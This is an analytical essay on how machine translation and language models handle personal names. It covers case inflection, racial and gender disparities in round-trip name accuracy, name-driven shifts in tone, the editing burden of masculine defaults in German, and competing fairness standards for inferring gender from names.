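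The rules still failed on more than half of the Lithuanian words that needed an ending. Subjects are easy to recognise, but several other Lithuanian cases depend on what the sentence means, and the program covered only the most common patterns. The German version relied on a dictionary that contained about 70% of the terms. Names are especially likely to be missing from such a dictionary, although regular endings can help, as they did for unknown Lithuanian nouns.

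Rules based only on a name's spelling also go wrong. Pouliquen and colleagues wrote software to recognise names in news articles, and had to stop it from treating the final "o" of "Romano" in "Romano Prodi" as a Slovene case ending. In their Russian rules, "Ivan" takes endings but "Marko" does not.

A more basic weakness of Xu and Carpuat's approach is the assumption that the English sentence is enough to determine the case. In Icelandic, the case can also depend on the verb used in the translation. "Helga" is the subject of "Helga dreams of flying", so a rule that makes subjects nominative would choose "Helga", which would be read here as the accusative of the man's name Helgi. Choosing "Helgu" requires knowing that the translation will use "dreyma" and that this verb takes an accusative subject.

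The rules take the person's gender from the base form, so whoever put "Palinas" on the list had already decided that Palin was a man.

Newer systems leave the ending to a language model. In *It Takes Two* (2025), a language model revises a first translation to make sure it uses the listed terms. Erlendur puts the relevant part of its list into the prompt. Because the model has the whole sentence as context, it can in principle choose the case its translation needs.

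A name's case ending depends on the sentence around it, so it matters how much of that sentence the model sees. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 translate a reasoning test into Estonian, which has 14 cases. Each item is a sentence with a gap and two possible words to fill it. With a simple prompt, the models translated the two words as if they stood alone and usually left them in the nominative, even when the gap needed another case. A longer prompt fixed the endings in one published example but improved the translations only slightly overall. A program that translates names separately and inserts them afterwards risks the same mistake.

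Even finding the right entry on a list is harder when names have endings. Erlendur accepts any match that is at least 75% similar, so that an inflected word still leads to its base form. "Helgi" and "Helga" share four of their five letters, which makes them 80% similar, so an entry for Helgi could end up in the prompt for a text about Helga. Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues expect the language model to ignore false matches. Pouliquen and colleagues used a similar technique to group different spellings of one person's name, and warned that it could merge Mariana Gonzalez, a Venezuelan fencer, with Mariano Gonzalez, an Argentine footballer.

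## Are some groups' names translated worse, and can a name change a sentence's tone?

Systems got Icelandic names wrong because the grammar required an ending, but they also damage names that need no change. *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet* (Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a large test in which this happened to some groups' names more than to others. The researchers put American first names into English sentences, had three systems translate each sentence into another language and back, and checked whether the name returned intact.

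### Names from New York birth records

The names came from New York City's 2019 birth records, which list names by the baby's gender and the birth parent's race or ethnicity. The records leave out any name given to fewer than ten babies in a group. To find names closely tied to one group, such as Hispanic girls, Sandoval and colleagues calculated each name's weight of evidence. They divided the share of babies in the group with the name by the share among all other babies, and took the natural logarithm of the result. They counted names scoring 2 or more as typical of the group. For example, a name given to 74 in 10,000 Black girls and 10 in 10,000 other babies would just qualify, because the ratio is 7.4 and its logarithm is 2.0.

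This left 934 names, 483 for girls and 451 for boys. Some of the labels are odd. "Joanna" is among the three names most typical of Asian and Pacific Islander girls, perhaps because the ten-baby limit hides its use in other groups. The most typical White boys' names are Moshe, Chaim and Mordechai. Names that parents of every background use, such as "James", probably did not qualify, so the White male names used for comparison are not simply the most familiar names in English.

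Each of the 934 names was put into 16 sentence templates. Five are everyday phrases such as "My name is ___", and eleven come from professional biographies of people such as a dentist, a poet and an underground magician. Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and OPUS-MT translated the sentences into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and each translation back into English, for a total of 179,328 round trips (934 names × 16 templates × 3 systems × 4 languages). A name counted as correct only if it came back with the same spelling and capitalization.

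By this standard, Microsoft got 78% of names right, Google 73% and OPUS-MT 70%. General translation quality was again a poor predictor of accuracy on names, since OPUS-MT was only three points behind Google on names but 15 points behind on BLEU.

### Reading the odds ratios

Sandoval and colleagues compared the groups with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic of a name changes the odds of a correct result. Odds are the number of correct results divided by the number of wrong ones, so a name with 80 correct results in 100 has odds of 80 ÷ 20 = 4. An odds ratio is the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the odds. The model also accounts for some templates, languages and systems being harder than others.

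The model starts with odds of 3.92 for a White male name. It multiplies these odds by 0.92 if the name is female, and by 0.93 if it is Black, 1.21 if it is Hispanic or 1.20 if it is Asian or Pacific Islander. For female names in these three groups, it also multiplies the odds by an interaction term of 0.69 (Black), 0.62 (Hispanic) or 0.87 (Asian or Pacific Islander).

Comparing Black and Hispanic women's names with White men's requires multiplying all the factors, which gives 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.69 = 0.59 for Black women's names and 0.92 × 1.21 × 0.62 = 0.69 for Hispanic women's names. Black women's names therefore did worst. The paper's introduction cites only the interaction terms, 0.69 for Black women's names and 0.62 for Hispanic women's, as if they were the full comparison, which wrongly suggests that Hispanic women's names did worst.

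Converting the odds back into percentages gives these error rates for a typical template, language and system:

| Group | Male names wrong | Female names wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20.3% | 21.7% | 1.4 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 17.5% | 20.8% | 3.3 |
| Black | 21.5% | 30.2% | 8.7 |
| Hispanic | 17.4% | 27.0% | 9.6 |

The error rate is about 20% for White male names and about 30% for Black female names, which is roughly 50% higher. Sandoval and colleagues write that Black female names are mistranslated "about 41% more frequently", but 41% is the drop in the odds of a correct result (1 − 0.59), so their wording understates the difference.

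The gap between women's and men's names occurs mostly among Black and Hispanic names. The paper presents the factor of 0.92 for female names as the effect of gender in general, but it applies in full only to White names, where it adds little more than one error per hundred.

These differences are less certain than the published p-values, many of them 0.001 or lower, suggest. Each name appears in 192 round trips, and as in the German test, repeated results for one name are not independent, but the statistical model has no term for the individual name. If each name counted as a single observation, the comparison of White male with Black female names would rest on 211 names against 94, and the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. The true margin is probably smaller, because a name that fails in Chinese may succeed in Spanish. Even so, the evidence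 for the 10-point difference is moderate, and a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance.

Systems misread women's names more often than men's, perhaps partly because women's names are rarer. The full list in the birth records has 966 entries covering 26,820 girls and 969 covering 33,876 boys, or about 28 girls and 35 boys per entry. Girls' names in New York are therefore somewhat rarer, at least among babies. Sandoval and colleagues did not include name frequency in their model, so they cannot tell whether systems misread Black and Hispanic women's names because the names are rare.

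### What came back wrong

Sandoval and colleagues sorted the errors for a sample of 300 names by hand. The most common was a different spelling of the same name, such as "Amira" for "Amirah". Next came other names with similar sounds, as when "Brielle" returned as "Preel". Less often, the name became an ordinary word:

| Original | After the round trip |
|---|---|
| Pleased to meet you Amiyah | I'm happy to meet you mom |
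| Journee is a British poet… | Girls are a British poet… |
| What would you like to do Prince | What princes do you want to be |
| My name is Eve | I'm summer night |

In the last example, the name disappears altogether, which happened about as often as a name turning into an ordinary word.

Whether a changed spelling is an error is debatable. Sandoval and colleagues count it as one because even a small misspelling can hurt the person named. They add that many Black Americans' names are deliberate respellings of older names, so a system that changes "Journee" to "Journey" removes what made the name distinctive.

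But the changed spelling may not appear in the translation itself. Russian, Arabic and Chinese usually write foreign names by sound, so "Hannah" and "Hanna" can become the same Russian word. Nothing in that word shows whether the original ended in "h", so both translations can be correct and the name can still come back changed. Sandoval and colleagues argue that their results are a minimum because any error after a round trip must come from a mistake in at least one direction, but this is wrong for spelling variants.

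The share of names that a Russian or Chinese reader would see as damaged may therefore be well below the table's 20% to 30%. The comparison between groups is less affected, because groups with many errors and groups with few had a similar mix of error types. Leaving out spelling variants would probably lower all the rates by a similar proportion.

### What a round trip hides

Translating back can also make a bad translation look good. If a system leaves "Journee" in Latin letters in a Chinese sentence, the name comes back unchanged, although some Chinese readers could not pronounce it. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found that round trips predicted neither how good a system was nor how well a particular text would translate.

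More recent evidence better supports using round-trip translation to compare whole systems. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) ranked six language models by round trips through seven languages, including German, and the ranking agreed closely with users' ratings of the models (a correlation of 0.94). But the second translation can correct errors in the first, and research summarised in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, found only weak agreement with human ratings for single sentences.

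Sandoval and colleagues averaged over thousands of sentences, so errors that happen to be fixed in the translation back into English matter less than they would for one sentence. But averaging does not help with an error that the round trip always hides, such as the German gender error. The masculine "Gloria ist der Entwickler" goes back into English as "Gloria is the developer", which matches the original exactly, so a system could use masculine nouns for every woman and still get a perfect score.

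Tone is also difficult to test by translating a sentence into another language and back. If "proud" becomes a Chinese word for "arrogant", it may still come back as "proud", which hides the change. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, left deliberately ambiguous sentences out of its round trips because translating them requires choosing one meaning.

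### A test of tone

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by examining the Chinese translations directly. They started from a list of 110 English words that can express praise or blame, kept the 30 that suited sentences about people, and wrote a sentence template for each. In "[name] is so proud", the translation of "proud" can express satisfaction or arrogance. In "[name] collaborated with them", the translation of "collaborated" can mean "cooperate" or "collude".

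They filled the templates with the names of 140 celebrities, ten men and ten women from each of seven professions. They reasoned that a system learns associations with a famous name from the texts that mention it, so a popular singer might get more favourable words than a notorious gangster. Each name's score is the share of its 30 sentences translated with the favourable word. The researchers checked the translations by hand and added any new wordings to their lists.

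| System | Least favoured name | Most favoured name | Gap | Gap in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial A | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Commercial B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Commercial C | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 5 |
| OPUS-MT | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 8 |
| Own transformer | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 12 |

A second measure used software to rate how positive the whole Chinese sentence was, after replacing the name with "he" so that the name could not affect the rating. The published gaps run from 0.09 to 0.27. The 0.09 gap, for system C, must be a misprint, because the system's scores are 0.46 and 0.65, which differ by 0.19.

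### Is the gap larger than chance?

If a system always translates the same sentence in the same way, any gap above zero shows that names affect word choice, but not that the system favours particular people. The table compares the two most extreme of 140 names, which can be far apart by chance.

Wang and colleagues do not report what gap to expect by chance, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate. Suppose the name affects only five of the 30 words, and each of the five becomes favourable or unfavourable as if by a coin toss. Among 140 names, there will almost certainly be one with all five favourable and one with none. The gap is then 5 ÷ 30 = 0.17, the same as for system C. With ten such words, the expected gap is about 0.26, and with 20 it is about 0.38.

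The observed gaps could therefore come from arbitrary reactions to names, but they could also reflect a consistent bias toward some of them. A better test would check whether the names that get more positive translations in half of the sentences also get them in the other half. Wang and colleagues do not report such a check. They also do not say which celebrities ranked first and last, so readers cannot tell whether well-liked celebrities got more positive translations. Their remedy reduced the largest gap from 0.40 to 0.21, which suggests that the contexts in which names appear in the training texts contribute to the gaps.

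The method in Kumar's *Lost in Translation* (2026) would help compare groups. Kumar studied whether language models' preference for stereotypes changes when test sentences are translated, and first measured how much the scores changed when the English was only reworded. Kumar then randomly flipped the sign of each sentence's change 20,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an average as large as the real one. The same procedure could compare tone between men's and women's names, sentence by sentence.

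Wang and colleagues broke down the results for commercial system A by gender and profession. Men and women had similar average scores, but women's varied more. Athletes got more favourable words than actors. Actors did better than actresses, but female politicians and entrepreneurs did better than male ones. Each of these groups has only ten people, so the differences are weak evidence, and the list of male authors mistakenly includes Emily Dickinson. The translations in which Alice fares worse than James are real, but they do not represent a general pattern against women.

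The word lists have problems as well. For "aggressive", the published list swaps the labels, marking "ambitious" as negative and "offensive" as positive. For "[name] wants to frame him", the favourable option is a Chinese word for "shape", which is a mistranslation rather than a kinder word. A higher score can therefore mean a worse translation.

### Race and nationality terms

Wang and colleagues also put eight words for race or nationality into the templates, alone and followed by "man" or "woman". The method is the same as for names, but the results are not evidence of name bias. In commercial system A, "Black man" and "Japanese man" got the fewest favourable words, while "Asian" and "Australian" got the most. The researchers left out "Black" and "White" on their own because the system translated them as colours.

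Adding "man" or "woman" often changed the score considerably, but neither word scored consistently higher. An added word can shift a translation for reasons unrelated to the quality being tested, as with the adjectives in Troles and Schmid's German experiment. Each score also rests on only 30 sentences, so its margin of error is up to 0.18 either way. The low score for "Black man" justifies a larger test but is too uncertain to establish a bias by itself.

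### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years appears to repeat either experiment, but names still turn into ordinary words. In April 2026, Kumar used Google Translate to translate English test sentences into seven languages, not including German, and had a language model judge the results. In around 30 of nearly 2,500 translations, or about 4% of the 768 imperfect ones, a name became a common word, such as "Ebony" becoming the word for the wood. Kumar did not compare the names of different groups.

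*Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) looks for social bias in translations by language models. Its method flags a translation when certain words or names differ from a human translation and the overall meaning has also changed. This can find suspicious sentences, but it cannot show that a name caused the change, because it does not swap the name while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

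Language models might show smaller differences in tone than the 2022 systems did. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) found that language models' translations were more neutral in politeness than texts by native speakers, and rarely very polite or very impolite. If a model mostly uses mild words, its translations are less likely to praise one person and insult another. But politeness is not the same as approval, and the study did not vary names.

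The closest German evidence concerns writing rather than translation. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real, anonymous job profiles, each combined with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. They then removed the names, replaced forms such as "Beraterin" (female consultant) with "Berater", and trained a simple program to guess from the remaining words which kind of name the model had received.

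| Model | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Guessing at random would give 50%, so the gender of the name clearly changed the wording, while its origin hardly did. The most reliable clue to gender was "Fachkraft" (specialist), a gender-neutral noun that all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann" and Gemini tended to use "Profi". Leininger and colleagues found that the models did not consistently describe men as more assertive or women as more caring, so the difference in vocabulary is not clear evidence of a difference in tone.

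A translator has less choice of words than a résumé writer, because the translation has to follow the English text, but some choice remains. For example, "specialist" could become the gender-neutral "Fachkraft" or the masculine "Fachmann". If a model used "Fachkraft" mainly for women, a German test that counted only masculine and feminine nouns would miss the pattern.

### What carries over to German

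Sandoval and colleagues did not test German, and they published no separate results for Spanish, the only one of their four languages that uses the Latin alphabet. Most of the spelling errors should be rarer in German, where a system can copy "Amirah" as it is. Translating English into German and back also tends to preserve the wording. In Kumar's experiment, 28% of the texts came back from German unchanged, compared with 16% from Finnish and under 10% from Japanese.

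Names that are also words could still be translated literally. "Miracle is a software engineer" would then begin with "Das Wunder" ("the miracle") in German. Because German capitalises every noun, a reader who saw only "Wunder" could not tell from the capital letter whether it was a name.

The American groups do not transfer well. *MBBQ* (2024), a multilingual test of stereotypes, leaves out sentences with personal names because names do not have the same associations in every language. A study for German readers would need names that suggest a particular background to people in Germany, such as Turkish or Polish names. The résumé results give no reason to assume that the differences between those groups would match the differences in New York.

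The tone test would be easier to adapt to German. "Proud" would not work as a test word, because "stolz" covers both its senses. But "stubborn" can become "hartnäckig" (persistent) or "stur" (pig-headed), and "shrewd" can become "klug" (clever) or "gerissen" (crafty). With enough such pairs and several names for each group, researchers could find out whether German translations describe some groups more favourably than others.

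## What would be fair to the person named?

If a German translation of a woman's biography calls her "der Entwickler", someone has to notice and correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that such errors can distress the people named and expose vendors to libel claims, though they give no examples. The strongest evidence of a burden comes from an experiment that timed people while they corrected translations.

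### The extra work of correcting feminine forms

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, asked 88 people to correct sentences from Google Translate so that they described either a woman or a man. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. Each sample contained 250 English sentences. Two different people edited each translation, one for each gender, so that neither had already practised on the same sentence.

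Most samples came from Wikipedia biographies and gave no clue to gender, as in "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor". Another sample came from first-person statements by TED speakers. In the last sample, words such as "she" showed the gender. The times are in hours and minutes.

| Sample | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
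| German, no cue | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Spanish, no cue | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| Italian, no cue | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Italian, no cue, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |
| Italian, talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, gender stated | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |

In German, the feminine versions took more than four times as long to edit as the masculine ones, and needed 15.6 edits per 100 words against about 2.5. The masculine versions needed few edits because the translations already defaulted to masculine forms. An explicit gender cue in the English narrowed the gap, but the feminine versions in the last row still took 36% longer.

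The ratios of editing times are probably too high, because Savoldi and colleagues counted zero time for any sentence that needed no change, although an editor has to read a sentence to know that. The German sample had 210 such sentences in the masculine versions and only 22 in the feminine ones. If checking each took ten seconds, the feminine versions would take about 2 hours 16 minutes and the masculine ones about 1 hour 5 minutes, a ratio of about two instead of four. The counts of changed sentences do not have this problem. Averaged over all six samples, the feminine versions needed 3.2 times as many edits, although the paper's summary says four times.

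Savoldi and colleagues also estimated who pays for the extra edits. They used a price scheme for Italian in which the rate per word rises once a text needs more than 10 edits per 100 words. The feminine versions averaged 10.9 edits and the masculine ones 4.6, so correcting 5,629 words cost €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones. This 14% difference depends on the threshold. If the feminine versions had needed slightly fewer edits, they would have cost the same as the masculine ones, and the translator would have done the extra work unpaid. That already happens under the other common scheme, a fixed price per word.

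The experiment did not vary the names, so these results measure the extra editing work caused by the masculine default, not by name bias. A recognisable woman's name might have led Google Translate to use more feminine forms. Every sentence also had to mark someone's gender, which is realistic for biographies and CVs but not for most texts. Still, no other study of gender in translation measures the extra work in hours, and automatic scores are a poor substitute, since the difference in BLEU between feminine and masculine versions was only weakly related to the difference in editing work (a correlation of −0.19).

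### Harms that editing time does not measure

Researchers distinguish allocative harms, which are losses of time, money or opportunity, from representational harms, which lie in how a system portrays people. Sandoval and colleagues apply both ideas to names. A person whose name comes out wrong gets worse service for the same price, and may find it harder to apply for jobs or get credit for work. The person may also suffer a denial of self-identity, which means the system prevents them from presenting themselves as they wish. Erasure occurs when a system routinely removes the traces of a group, and alienation when it marks a group as outsiders.

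A system that calls Gloria "der Entwickler", the masculine form of "the developer", gives her a worse service and denies her the description she would probably choose. If it does the same to most women, German readers will read about fewer female developers than the English texts described, which is erasure. Manna and colleagues classify the underrepresentation of women in male-dominated jobs as an allocative harm, but they do not measure any effect on women's careers.

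The evidence for the psychological harms is indirect. Sandoval and colleagues rely on research in schools, where pupils of colour whose teachers mispronounced or anglicised their names felt that their culture was not valued. They argue that software that keeps getting a name wrong could have a similar effect, but they did not question anyone whose name a system had mistranslated.

They also point out that people differ in how they want their names translated. Some keep the same spelling in every language, while others want accents in Spanish but not in English, or use an entirely different first name in Chinese. An outside translator cannot know what a person prefers without asking.

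A name can also suggest social class. In Germany, people associate "Kevin" with a lower class, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, a critique of how language researchers use names. A translation system that learned this association might choose less flattering words for someone named Kevin, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### What German readers take from a masculine noun

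A masculine noun would do less harm if German readers treated it as neutral. Most experiments on this concern groups. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, a study of how users respond to job adverts, describes a much-cited experiment by Gygax and colleagues. Participants read a sentence about a group such as social workers, named in the German version with a masculine plural noun. They then judged whether a second sentence about "the men" or "the women" in the group made sense after the first. In German and French, they accepted "the men" more often and more quickly.

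*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) repeated an older experiment on a much larger scale. Twelve laboratories invited people to a survey supposedly about media use. It asked them, in randomly varied wording, to name three politicians, three singers, three athletes and three television hosts. For the 1,479 people who named all 12 celebrities, the table shows how many were women.

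| Wording of the request | Example | Women named, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic masculine | Politiker | 2.5 |
| Both forms | Politikerinnen und Politiker | 3.6 |
| Capital I | PolitikerInnen | 5.5 |

The difference between the generic masculine and the other two wordings was 0.84 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. The original study, from 2001, found 0.59 with only 90 participants. The figure for the capital I may be inflated, because "PolitikerInnen" looks almost like the feminine plural "Politikerinnen", and some people may have thought the survey was only about women. The effect of naming both forms is harder to attribute to a misreading, but it amounts to about one extra woman in twelve.

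In a larger analysis of 2,697 people, inclusive wordings, such as the asterisk, led people to name more women than either the generic masculine or a neutral wording did. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how common each participant thought women were in each field. Avoiding the masculine may therefore not be enough to make readers think of women.

These results are for plural nouns that refer to people in general, so they apply only partly to a sentence about one named person. A German reader of "Gloria ist der Entwickler" will probably still think of a woman and assume the translation is wrong. But a reader who does not recognise "Adalynn" or "Inaaya" as a woman's name will take "der Entwickler" to mean that this person is a man. The masculine noun is likely to mislead most when the name is unfamiliar in Germany, and rare names may also be the names that systems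 handle worst.

### The argument for reading gender from a name

Wang and colleagues' view that a system has to estimate the gender of a name can be spelled out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A German noun for a person usually has to be masculine or feminine.
2. The right form is the one that matches the person's gender.
3. When nothing else in the sentence shows that gender, the name is the best evidence.
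4. The system should therefore infer the gender from the name and choose the noun accordingly.

Saunders and Olsen accept that the noun should match the person. They dispute the rest.

A translator into German does not always have to choose a gender. They can write "Gloria entwickelt Software" ("Gloria develops software") or use "Entwickler*in", and a translation system can show two translations instead of one. The first premise holds for a system that must produce a single sentence in conventional German. Most systems work this way because their designers decided they should, not because grammar requires it.

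The name is also weaker evidence of gender than it seems. "Andrea" and "Nicola" are usually men's names in Italy but women's names in Germany. Gautam and colleagues mention that German authorities, which regulate first names, accepted such names only after a court judgment. A system that relies on German or American naming habits is therefore likely to use "Ingenieurin", the feminine form, when it translates an English article about an Italian engineer called Andrea.

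A human translator might guess from the surname that Andrea Rossi is a man and Andrea Müller a woman. This will usually work, but it means guessing someone's national background to guess their gender, and it fails for a German woman who has an Italian father or husband.

Even a famous person's full name may not be enough to determine their gender. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system could look people up in a database that stores each person's gender and pronouns. For "Taylor Lautner", the database would need two entries, one for the actor and one for his wife. In a film review from the 2010s, the name almost certainly means the actor, but a system given one undated sentence cannot tell that it comes from such a review. Saunders and Olsen add that storing people's gender for this purpose may be wrong even where the information exists. Some systems also hide names for privacy, so they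 can detect that a sentence contains a name but cannot identify it.

Some people also choose names that aren't typical of their gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names picked a gender-neutral one. A system that infers gender from names will get some of these people's genders wrong, however good its statistics about names become.

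Saunders and Olsen object to the conclusion on moral grounds. They compare inferring that Gloria is a woman with inferring that a mechanic is a man or a nurse is a woman. Most mechanics are men, yet researchers count it as bias when a system translates every mechanic as male. If a high probability does not justify the guess about mechanics, it is hard to see why it should justify the guess about Gloria.

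The comparison between names and jobs is imperfect because parents in most societies choose a name partly to show a child's gender, while a job is only a statistical clue to it. This makes the guess about Gloria more reasonable, but it doesn't help a man called Andrea, whose parents chose a male name that German readers take as female.

### Four standards of fairness

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of what a fair system would do.

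Wang and colleagues ask for equal accuracy, meaning that a system should choose the expected noun as often for women's names as for men's. Developers can easily test this with invented sentences, but the expected noun depends on birth statistics, not on any real person.

A second standard, agreement with the person's own gender, matters most to the person named and is the hardest to test. Gautam and colleagues stress that only the people themselves can supply the correct answers, and that answers from one population do not carry over to another. They cite a comparison of tools that guess gender or race from names with the self-descriptions of nearly 20,000 social science authors. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, but this range covers both kinds of guess, so it does not show how badly the worst tool did on gender.

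Saunders and Olsen propose testing whether the output stays the same when only the name changes. A system could react to the presence of a name, for example by offering several translations, but "Gloria" and "James" should lead to the same result. By this standard, changing "Kunsthändler" to "Kunsthändlerin" because of the name is an error, although Wang and colleagues want systems to make that change.

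Staliūnaitė and colleagues want a system to be confident when the source states the gender and uncertain when it does not. Ideally, a gender-ambiguous sentence would give the masculine and the feminine equal probability. They measure this by comparing how much a system's translations vary in the two situations:

relative entropy = (entropy with a stated gender − entropy without one) ÷ the average of the two

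A good system should score below zero. OPUS-MT scored (1.23 − 1.12) ÷ 1.175, or about 0.09, in Spanish, so its output varied more when the gender was clear than when it was unclear. In Ukrainian, it scored −0.10. A bias towards women also worsens the score. The altered Ukrainian system, which had weaker stereotypes, used only feminine nouns for a mechanic referred to as "they", and the entropy fell.

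No system that writes a single masculine or feminine noun can meet all four standards. Suppose a system uses the feminine with the same probability *p* for every name. Its accuracy is then *p* for women's names and 1 − *p* for men's. These are equal only if *p* is 0.5, and then half of the nouns are wrong. If the texts mention equal numbers of women and men, a system that ignores names will choose the right noun for about half of them, whatever *p* is.

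The table compares three simple rules, assuming equal numbers of women and men and names that are right about gender nine times in ten.

| Standard | Follow the name | Always masculine | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy for men's and women's names | met | not met | met, at 50% |
| Agreement with the person's own gender | 90% of people | 50% | 50% |
| Same output whatever the name | not met | met | met |
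| Even odds when the source is ambiguous | not met | not met | met |

Choosing the gender by coin toss meets three of the four standards, but no publisher would want a translation that calls Gloria "der Entwickler" about half the time. Standards that make sense for judging a system's probabilities can give absurd results when the system has to print one word. Staliūnaitė and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and say that a system should ask for clarification or offer several translations when there is real ambiguity.

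A system can be uncertain about gender without giving both options even odds. If 90% of people with a given name are women, a system that gives the feminine a 90% probability has the right degree of uncertainty, but it is still using the name. Staliūnaitė and colleagues rule this out by treating names as one of the cues that should make no difference.

### A thousand people with one name

Suppose 1,000 people share a name, and 900 are women, 90 are men and 10 are non-binary people who want neither "Entwickler" nor "Entwicklerin". An English text describes each of them as a developer and gives no other cue to their gender. The table shows how many people get a noun of the wrong gender.

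| Translation | Women | Men | Non-binary people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always feminine | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Always masculine | 900 | 0 | 10 | 910 |
| Both forms offered, and the user knows the person | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both forms offered, and the user follows the name | 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Neutral wording | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system has to print one gendered noun, the feminine is wrong for far fewer people. The masculine would be fairer only if a wrong noun were more than ten times as bad for each man as for each woman. That is hard to defend, particularly because the masculine is also wrong for the non-binary people.

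But Wang and colleagues' test would give the first rule a perfect score. The test treats the name as a woman's name and counts a feminine noun as correct every time, so it misses the errors for the 100 people whom that noun doesn't fit. Comparing accuracy for real women and real men can also miss these errors. If a second name belongs to 900 men, 90 women and 10 non-binary people, a system that always follows the names is right about 900 of the 990 women and 900 of the 990 men. Accuracy is then equal for women and men, although all the errors fall on people whose gender is unusual for their name.

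The case for inferring gender from a name also weakens quickly as the name becomes less typical of one gender. Gautam and colleagues give the example of "Miaoran", which a tool might rate as 60% female. Translating everyone with that name as a woman would then misgender 400 people in 1,000.

Offering both the masculine and feminine forms works best when the user is writing about a colleague or herself. Someone reading a news article about a stranger has no more information than the system had, and will probably pick the feminine because of the name. The software has then passed the guess on to the user, who can at least see that the English doesn't specify the person's gender and try to find out.

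Neutral wording puts nobody in the wrong category, but it has drawbacks that the table does not show. German writers almost always use the feminine noun for a named woman, so neutral wording would leave out the gender of 900 women where an ordinary German text would have included it. In the celebrity experiment, neutral wording was also less effective than inclusive forms at bringing women to mind. And if a system used neutral wording only for doubtful names, it would single out people with those names.

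"Entwickler*in" would include non-binary people without hiding the women. Critics say that such forms make German uglier and harder to understand. Friedrich and Krenz (2025), in *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures*, showed 272 people a lecture with either masculine or inclusive forms, and found no statistically significant loss of comprehensibility or appeal with the inclusive ones. But a form that suits a general audience may not suit an individual, such as a woman who calls herself "Entwicklerin" and doesn't want an asterisk in her biography.

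### What each side can answer

Supporters of inference can reply that ignoring names doesn't make a system neutral, because the system then falls back on its default. TowerPlus used the masculine for 89% of the German nouns when the English said "they", so a version that ignored names would use masculine nouns for about 800 of the 900 women. Telling developers to stop inferring gender from names without offering an alternative would leave those women worse off than a crude guess would.

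Those who want translations to follow the gender a name suggests can also argue that doing so respects some of the people their opponents want to protect. According to Gautam and colleagues, many transgender people choose a new name to express their gender. A transgender woman who has named herself Gloria has shown how she wants to be described, and a system that calls her "der Entwickler", the masculine form of "developer", goes against that choice.

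Opponents can answer that inference errors fall repeatedly on the same people. Every system that has learned the same statistics will use the wrong noun for a man called Andrea every time, not just in 10% of the German texts about him, and he has to correct each error. Wang and colleagues leave transgender and non-binary people to future research. Gautam and colleagues reject that kind of postponement because it treats the people who already bear most of the errors as an acceptable loss.

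Gautam and colleagues also separate describing from prescribing. In their view, researchers may show that a system associates "Marius" with men, and may, with some reservations, test it on invented people, but saying that a system should make this association turns a common assumption about names into a rule. They criticise Wang and colleagues for assuming that some names have an "obvious gender".

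Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. (This is Angelina Wang, not the Jun Wang of the 2022 test.) By that definition, every prediction is illegitimate to some degree, even a correct one, because it treats gender as something that others can work out. But an illegitimate prediction can still produce a valid measurement of discrimination, and is sometimes the only way to get one.

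They explain this with the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which puts women and femininity at a disadvantage, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who do not fit the usual expectations of men and women. Names can help measure traditional sexism, because a recruiter who discriminates against women when reading applications is reacting to the name. They are a poor tool for measuring oppositional sexism, and using them adds to it. In the example of the thousand people, the masculine default mainly harms the 900 women, and following the name harms the 100 others. Anyone who tests for only one of these harms will therefore favor the rule that causes the other.

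Dong and Wang's defence covers statistics about groups, but a translation system makes a statement about an individual each time. Their defence would therefore support the 2022 test, which used names to expose a bias, more readily than a system that acts on the names. Their conditions for accepting such a prediction can still be applied to translation. The prediction must bring a benefit that no reasonable alternative could, and restrict people no more than its purpose requires.

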